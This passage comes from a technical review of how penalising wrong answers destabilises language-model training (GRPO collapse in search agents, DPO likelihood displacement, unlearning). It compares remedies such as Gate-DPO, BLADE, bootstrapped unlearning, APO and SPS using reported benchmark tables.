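In another test, Karaman and colleagues capped the ratio at 1, which weakened the push on tokens that had become more likely. Suppose the probability of a token in a wrong answer has risen from 0.05 at sampling to 0.5. Its ratio is 10, so the push on its logit is 10 × (1 − 0.5), or 5, but the cap reduces the push to 0.5. With the cap, accuracy collapsed early in training, and answers became much longer because the model repeated itself. They conclude that the capped penalty was too weak to reverse the rise of repetitive tokens, which means repetition can come from too little suppression as well as too much.

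This second result conflicts with the success of Le Roux and colleagues, who also capped the ratio at 1 for wrong answers. They applied the cap to whole answers, used a different model and trained on much shorter solutions. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

When Karaman and colleagues trained only on right answers, accuracy also fell late in the run under some settings, but gradually. The sudden collapses occurred only in runs with penalties.

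### A feedback loop in models that search

A model that uses tools must also continue from text it did not write. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a search, receives three passages, and can search again before answering. Training skips the tokens in the passages, but they still affect what the model predicts next. The advantage depends only on whether the final answer is right.

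GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for both sizes, whether training started from the base model or from the version tuned to follow instructions. In the run that Deng and colleagues examined most closely, the decline had three phases:

- *Stagnation.* The probability of correct responses stayed nearly constant while the reward rose.
- *Steady decay.* From about step 60 to step 120, correct responses slowly became less likely. The reward still rose, and the size of the gradients stayed stable.
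- *Acceleration.* After about step 120, the probability of correct responses dropped sharply and the gradients grew rapidly. The reward began to fall, and training then collapsed.

A developer watching only the reward during the second phase would therefore have thought the model was still improving.

They measured the effect of single updates with the test from the work on single-turn GRPO, resetting the model after each question. They used the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model and the first 50 training questions, keeping those with both correct and incorrect responses. As training progressed, the updates caused larger falls in the log-probability of correct responses. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions, although it was meant to favour them. This is a more severe form of the displacement found in single-turn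 GRPO.

Correct and wrong responses had also become harder to tell apart. Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a wrong response as correct if it retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct response. The share of wrong responses with a correct first search rose sharply during training and reached about 60% by step 140. The model was learning to search well, but GRPO still penalised good searches whenever the final answer was wrong. The first search lost probability faster than the step after it, and eventually the model began to write random, senseless tokens in its place.

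When right and wrong responses share a search, the reward on it can cancel or outweigh the penalties. In a group with one right and three wrong responses, the advantages are +1.73 for the right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four begin with exactly the same search, the pushes on it cancel. If the right response shares it with only two of the wrong ones, the net push is +0.58. But if two searches retrieve the same documents with different wording, the penalty on one can also lower the probability of the other because their hidden vectors are similar, without a matching reward to cancel it.

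The loop arises because the push on a penalised token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push grows as the model becomes less confident. Penalising a wrong response then has more effect on similar correct ones, which lowers confidence further. Search results contribute to this, since Deng and colleagues found that responses became less likely with each extra round of searching.

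Low probabilities also allow very large ratios. If a penalised token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 between sampling and training, its ratio is 100, and GRPO's clipping does not limit it. This could help explain why the gradients grow suddenly, which a push of at most 1 per logit cannot cause alone.

The single-update test is stronger evidence for this account than the curves from the full run. When a model samples its own responses, their average log-probability is the negative of the entropy of its distribution over responses. Falling likelihood and rising entropy are therefore closely related, and plotting both cannot show that one caused the other. Adding a loss term that prevented the fall in likelihood stopped the collapse, which supports the view that the fall contributes to it. However, such a term also keeps the model close to its earlier version, which could help for other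 reasons.

GRPO does not always collapse when a model searches, either. YSS and colleagues also trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on questions that require searching. They began with supervised training on the task and found GRPO generally stable over 600 steps, though the models often stopped improving early. The supervised stage may have protected the models, but YSS and colleagues also used much looser clipping.

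Larger models can fail too. Yang (2026) reports in *ANCORA* that Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model for writing formal proofs, underwent an early "format collapse" during GRPO training. Its developers responded by randomly discarding some penalised samples.

### Sharper or flatter predictions

In the search experiments, entropy rose slowly at first and then sharply before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed. Huo and colleagues report the opposite problem in GRPO on single-turn mathematics. They argue that squeezing concentrates probability on a few solutions and leaves others unexplored.

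Their evidence for sharpening is indirect. They measured Pass@128 on five competitions with 150 problems in total. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on sets of 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 questions.

| Model | Solved before training | Solved after GRPO, across the three training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60 of 150 | 54 to 56 |
| 7 billion parameters | 52 of 150 | 71 to 76 |

The smaller model lost a few problems, as sharpening would predict, but the larger one gained many. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model started with sharper predictions and that GRPO sharpened them further. They did not measure the token distributions, so this is a hypothesis.

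Zhu and colleagues measured entropy, which gives more direct evidence. It fell fastest when they trained on correct answers alone, so much of the sharpening under GRPO may come from rewarding likely answers rather than from squeezing.

The findings on search and on mathematics are compatible because whether training sharpens or flattens the model's predictions depends on which updates dominate. Rewards on likely tokens and penalties on tokens that have become unlikely usually sharpen the predictions, as in the runs by YSS and colleagues on one kind of token at a time. Penalties on likely tokens and rewards on unlikely ones usually flatten them.

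The search experiments best fit the two cases that flatten the distribution, which are penalising likely tokens and rewarding unlikely ones. Wrong responses increasingly began with good searches, which the model had learned to favour, so many of the penalties probably fell on likely tokens. Once the distribution had flattened, correct responses would also contain more unlikely tokens, and rewarding those would flatten it further.

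This reading differs from Deng and colleagues' explanation, which emphasises wrong responses with low probability. Such responses produce large pushes, but in a single prediction, penalising an unlikely token normally lowers entropy, so low probability alone does not explain entropy's rise. Counting how many penalised tokens were peaks and how many were valleys at each stage would help decide between the two accounts.

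### Mismatched software as a rival explanation

Training can be off-policy even when nobody reuses old answers. Tian and colleagues point out that developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.1% lower than the sampling program did, it would treat a 1,000-token answer as only about 37% as likely.

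Several research groups attribute collapse to this mismatch. YSS and colleagues list proposed remedies, including a more precise 16-bit number format, an adaptive learning rate, and steps to make both programs send each token through the same parts of a model. They say existing remedies for mismatch and drift are effective in practice but do not make stability predictable.

Mismatch cannot fully explain collapse, because changing the penalties while keeping the same software often determines whether it happens. Arnal and colleagues prevented collapse by lowering the baseline by 0.1, and Tian and colleagues prevented it by leaving out the text after a trigger. YSS and colleagues found that a model stayed stable when trained only on tokens with positive advantages but collapsed when trained only on tokens with negative advantages.

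Deng and colleagues add that PPO is comparatively stable on search tasks where GRPO collapses, which a difference between programs does not explain. This argument is weaker because PPO also estimates advantages differently and tends to learn more slowly, so it may take longer to collapse in the same way.

Numerical mismatch between the sampling and training programs can also act together with negative gradients. The mismatch works like a small amount of staleness, so the training program may penalise tokens to which it assigns a lower probability than the sampling program did. The effect of those penalties depends on the same ratios, contexts and shared weights as with old samples. Experiments that keep the software fixed show that penalties matter, but they do not measure how much mismatch adds to the damage.

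## Methods that limit the damage

Researchers have tried to make negative gradients safer by changing how strong they are, which model training starts from, where the removed probability goes, which other losses counteract them, and which examples they apply to. Most of these changes have a drawback, usually weaker suppression or more computation. Few experiments compare the methods under the same conditions.

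### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

DPO's weight shrinks as the model separates a pair of answers, but this also weakens the upward push on the preferred answer. Mouiche and Bahi add a gate γ that reduces only the push on the rejected answer, and only when that answer is already unlikely:

γ = σ( α · (s − τ) )

Here s summarises the probabilities that the current model gives the rejected answer's tokens, τ is a threshold, and α is 50. In one version, s is the geometric mean of those probabilities and τ is 0.10. The gate is then 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. In the other version, s is the tenth percentile of those probabilities and τ is 0.005. This gate never falls below 0.44, so at most it roughly halves the push.

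The gate multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio inside the DPO loss. In terms of the gradients g⁺ and g⁻ of the two answers, a small step changes the preferred answer by

Δ log p(y⁺) = η · w · ( ‖g⁺‖² − γ · g⁺·g⁻ )

If the gradients are 60 degrees apart and γ is 0.5, the preferred answer becomes less likely only when g⁻ is more than four times as long as g⁺. Without the gate, this happens when g⁻ is more than twice as long. The gate also reduces how much the gap between the answers counts in the loss, so the shared weight w shrinks more slowly and the preferred answer keeps its upward push for longer.

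Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies in one setup. They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and measured average changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO.

| Method | What it changes | Gap between answers | Preferred answers | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended supervised training, then DPO | Trains on both answers first | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
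| DPO-Shift | Scales all penalties by one shared factor | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Also pulls each answer's log-ratio toward a fixed target | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | Weakens penalties on unlikely answers | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | Weakens penalties on unlikely answers | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

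Both gates reversed the fall in the likelihood of preferred answers, but they made the gap between preferred and rejected answers about 40% smaller and increased training time by less than 5%. Cal-DPO did almost as well without checking whether the rejected answer was unlikely, and IPO removed most of the fall. A loss with a definite target may therefore provide much of the same protection.

The gated models also gained on preferred answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, although plain DPO did little or no harm in some of them. The size of the effect is uncertain because plain DPO lowered preferred answers by only 4.8, instead of 11.9, in a separate test of different thresholds with the same model, dataset and amount of training.

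There is less evidence that the gate improves what a model writes. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, run twice with the same random seeds. Although the gate protected the probability of preferred answers, many outputs from both methods still looped, which Mouiche and Bahi attribute to the small training budget. When prompted to describe the sea, the DPO model repeated "flat" more than 50 times, and the gated model's answer also ended in a loop.

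For unlearning, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues replace the penalty on a particular token with a push toward uncertainty. At each position in the text to be forgotten, BLADE's loss is

max( 0, τ · log V − H )

where H is the entropy of the prediction, V is the vocabulary size and τ is a constant between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches the chosen fraction of its maximum, the gradient is exactly zero.

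Raising entropy works against squeezing. A small step changes the logit of token k by −η · p(k) · (log p(k) + H). In the five-word example, this lowers the logit of "mat" by 0.37η and raises the other four by between 0.04η (for "moon") and 0.15η (for "sofa"). Raising entropy too much can make predictions so flat that the model writes random words.

BLADE's main scores do not rule this out. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested it on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, using a score that combines general utility, a low probability for the original answers, and low word overlap with them. BLADE scored about 0.80 when forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, while the strongest competing method, PDU, scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80.

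However, a model retrained without those authors scored only 0.66 to 0.68. BLADE scored higher because its answers shared almost no words with the originals (a ROUGE-L of about 0.04, compared with about 0.4 for the retrained model). Overlap so far below the retrained model's may mean that BLADE's answers are no longer normal text. The judge model checked forgotten questions for leaked facts but rated writing quality only on retained questions.

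### Making the rejected answer likely first

Ren and Sutherland leave the DPO penalty unchanged but first run supervised training on both the preferred and the rejected answers, instead of the preferred ones alone. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO penalises fewer low-probability tokens and should cause less squeezing.

They ran two passes of supervised training on this version and the usual one, followed by identical DPO. Two judge models then chose between the outputs. The table shows how often the judges preferred the version trained on both answers.

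| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The version trained on both answers starts slightly worse than the usual one, because it has also learned to write the rejected answers, but it overtakes the usual one during DPO. Its top-ranked tokens also gained less probability, as Ren and Sutherland expected. The method requires supervised training on twice as many answers.

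The comparison by Mouiche and Bahi supports only part of this account. The extra supervised training reduced the fall in unrelated text from 27.6 to 20.3, which fits squeezing, but preferred answers fell as much as before. That continued fall fits the explanation based on similarity, since making a rejected answer likely does not make it less similar to the preferred one. The comparison used only one small model, and its results are not fully consistent. The figures in the table imply that rejected answers fell by 21.1, while another table in the paper gives 23.3.

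### Controlling where the probability goes

Li and colleagues found that NPO moved probability to paraphrases of the forgotten answer, so they also penalise the likely alternatives. They call this bootstrapping because the model's own predictions supply the extra targets.

The token-level version, BS-T, replaces the single unwanted token y with a mixture t. The token y has a share of 1 − λ, and the model's k most likely tokens divide the remaining λ in proportion to their probabilities. The logits then change by −η(t − p).

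On its own, this rule does little to prevent squeezing. If the k tokens already hold nearly all the probability, their part of the mixture is close to λp, so t − p is close to (1 − λ)(e_y − p), which is the gradient ascent update scaled down by a factor of 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2 and k = 2 in the five-word example, one step against "moon" at η = 1 raises "mat" from 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.80 under gradient ascent. Sharpening the predictions in the mixture with a temperature would put more of the penalty on "mat".

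The sequence-level version, BS-S, samples several likely answers to each question and penalises them as well. Penalising all of a model's answers as often as it produces them has no effect on average, so BS-S can lower the probability of likely answers only if it samples them more often than the current model would, for example at a low temperature or from an older version of the model.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores combine forgetting with utility. Every method except retraining included a loss on text the model was meant to retain.

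| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| BS-T | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| BS-S | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

In the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, adding sampled answers raised gradient ascent's score from 0.50 to 0.52 and left NPO's at 0.63. The token-level change alone raised gradient ascent's score from 0.50 to 0.63, although the algebra gives little reason to expect such a large gain. Part of the gain may come from a weaker push relative to the retain loss.

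Both versions removed the early rise in likely answers that occurs under gradient ascent and NPO. A judge model also rated their answers as less similar to the originals. These results support the idea that forgotten facts remain in likely paraphrases, but they do not show why the paraphrases became less likely.

On the WMDP benchmark, which tests hazardous knowledge, BS-S brought accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. General-knowledge accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with BS-S and to 44% with NPO.

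More thorough forgetting can also damage the writing. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the BS-T model named a "Taiwanese dialect" in a fluent sentence, while the BS-S model's answer included the phrase "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". BS-S is also slower because it must generate the extra answers. With more than five per question, training no longer fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Both versions are sensitive to the share given to the alternatives.

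For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues specify where the probability should go. In Anchored Policy Optimization (APO), training on a token y in a wrong answer minimises

1.05 · p(y) / p_old(y) − 0.1 · P(S) / P_ref(S)

where p_old is the probability at sampling. The set S contains the reference model's eight most likely next tokens, leaving out y. P(S) is their total probability under the current model, and P_ref(S) is the total under the reference. The first term is a slightly strengthened penalty, and the second pulls probability toward plausible alternatives. Wang and colleagues chose eight after checking 1,000 mathematics problems. The next token of the correct solution was the base model's top choice 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time.

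The pull is meant to counter squeezing, but it has the most effect when the penalised token is likely. It raises the logit of a token k in S by 0.1η · p(k) · (1 − P(S)) / P_ref(S). Suppose the list has three tokens instead of eight, and the current and reference models agree. Penalising "moon" leaves "mat", "sofa" and "floor" in S. Their combined probability is already 0.97, so the pull raises the logit of "mat" by only 0.002η. Penalising "mat" leaves "sofa" and "floor", whose logits rise by 0.054η and 0.019η, while those of "roof" and "moon" fall slightly.

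The pull therefore mainly stops probability from moving to implausible tokens after a penalty on a likely one. Because the pull is proportional to p(k), it also does little to restore a token whose probability has fallen almost to zero.

The experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared APO with several alternatives on the same training data. The table gives average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks. "Many attempts" means 256 per problem on three benchmarks and 16 on the other two. The KL penalty, a standard addition to reinforcement learning, grows as the model's predictions move further from the reference model's.

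| Method | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.7 | 76.6 |
| Negative sample reinforcement | 48.6 | 77.4 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 44.5 | 75.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on errors only | 46.8 | 75.1 |
| APO | 50.7 | 78.1 |

Without the pull, APO's accuracy on one attempt was 48.9%, so the pull accounts for most of the gain. The result also depends on tuning, since changing the factor from 1.05 to either 1.00 or 1.10 reduced accuracy to 49.2%. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO cut the share of problems solved in many attempts from 55.1% to 43.8%, and APO reached only 47.1%. APO also needs a reference model to supply the list of plausible tokens.

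Huo and colleagues try to restore variety after a model has lost it. Their method, Steering Probability Squeezing (SPS), alternates GRPO with short phases of ordinary training on the model's own stored answers. To keep more alternatives available, it favours answers the model gave a low probability, including wrong ones, so it risks reinforcing mistakes. The table shows how many of 150 competition problems the models solved at least once in 128 attempts.

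| Training questions | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, SPS | 7B, GRPO | 7B, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 55 | 63 | 72 | 75 |
| 5,000 | 54 | 68 | 76 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 68 | 71 | 77 |

With SPS, the models solved more problems in five of the six cases, but the larger model often became less accurate on a single attempt. With 5,000 training questions, its accuracy averaged 5.6% under SPS and 8.7% under GRPO.

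The reported settings also make it doubtful that the extra phases caused the gains. Each phase lasted four steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a thousandth of the rate for reinforcement learning. With an optimiser such as AdamW, those four steps would move the weights only about 1/250 as far as one reinforcement learning step. If the printed rate is correct, the extra phases can hardly have changed the model's predictions, and much of the difference may be due to chance or other details of the training schedule.

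### Adding an opposing force

Unlearning methods commonly add a retain loss, which trains the model in the ordinary way on text it should still know. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of this loss from 0 to 5 while using NPO to forget 10% of TOFU's fictional authors. As the weight increased, general utility rose throughout, while forget quality improved up to a weight of 2 and then declined.

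The improvement in forgetting is surprising, because the retain loss contains nothing about the authors to be forgotten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes particular facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Adding the retain loss requires more training and suitable text to retain.

Gradient ascent can still damage the model when a retain loss is added, because the combined loss has no minimum. The loss on retained text cannot fall below zero, but log p on the text to be forgotten can fall without limit. In the TOFU runs, gradient ascent with a retain loss still peaked in forget quality and then deteriorated sharply.

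BLADE uses stricter protection. Before each forgetting step, it takes several ordinary training steps on retained text. During the forgetting step, it adds a penalty if the loss on retained text exceeds a set budget. The penalty's coefficient rises quickly after a violation and falls slowly afterwards. BLADE also keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model.

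Toufikuzzaman and colleagues changed one part of their framework at a time while making a model forget a Harry Potter text. They also compared different forgetting losses within it.

| Version | Verbatim recall of forgotten text | Retained knowledge | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| No repair steps before forgetting | 0.000 | 0.631 | 0.819 |
| No cut-off in the entropy loss | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
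| Training all weights | 0.000 | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| No budget for retained text | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Gradient ascent as the forgetting loss | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| NPO as the forgetting loss | 0.997 | 0.662 | 0.009 |

The budget and the adapters mattered much more than the cut-off that sets the gradient to zero. Even with both in place, gradient ascent destroyed most of the knowledge the model was meant to retain. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also describe NPO's result as a catastrophic failure, but in that case the model kept this knowledge and failed to forget what it was meant to forget. Different settings might have made NPO's updates strong enough to cause forgetting. Each row comes from a single run.

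The budget may matter most when a developer makes repeated or larger requests to forget. On a collection of BBC news articles, BLADE initially scored 0.54, slightly below PDU at 0.58. When the amount to forget was four times as large, PDU's score fell to 0.005, and after two successive rounds of forgetting it was 0.02. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 in these tests and through four rounds. It took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as most other methods but needed only a fifth to a half of the memory. Retraining on the forgotten text could still bring back some of what BLADE had removed.

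In reinforcement learning for models that search, Deng and colleagues add a loss term that acts only when a response's likelihood falls. Unlike the KL penalty, which opposes changes in both directions, this term leaves the model free to make responses more likely. They report relative gains of 45.2% and 37.1% over GRPO. Plain GRPO had collapsed on this task, so these gains include the benefit of avoiding that collapse and may be smaller where training is already stable.

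### Choosing which negatives count

Developers can leave out or weaken penalties that do more harm than good, but each method has a drawback. Filtering preference pairs by CHES score discards most of the data. Weakening the penalty on tokens where it does harm, as Deng and colleagues did in GRPO, requires a comparison with the correct answers. Leaving out the text after an extremely unlikely token, as Tian and colleagues did, also removes any useful penalties later in the answer.

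Negative Self-Distillation, Pei and colleagues' method, takes its negatives from the model's own deliberately careless predictions, so it does not need a stored collection of failed answers. It pushes only weakly on confident tokens, which makes confident mistakes harder to correct.

Winner Advantage Policy Optimization, proposed by YSS and colleagues, drops all negative advantages. This removes the source of squeezing, and their runs with only positive advantages stayed stable. But training only on positive signals can reduce the variety of outputs, as it did when Zhu and colleagues trained only on correct answers.
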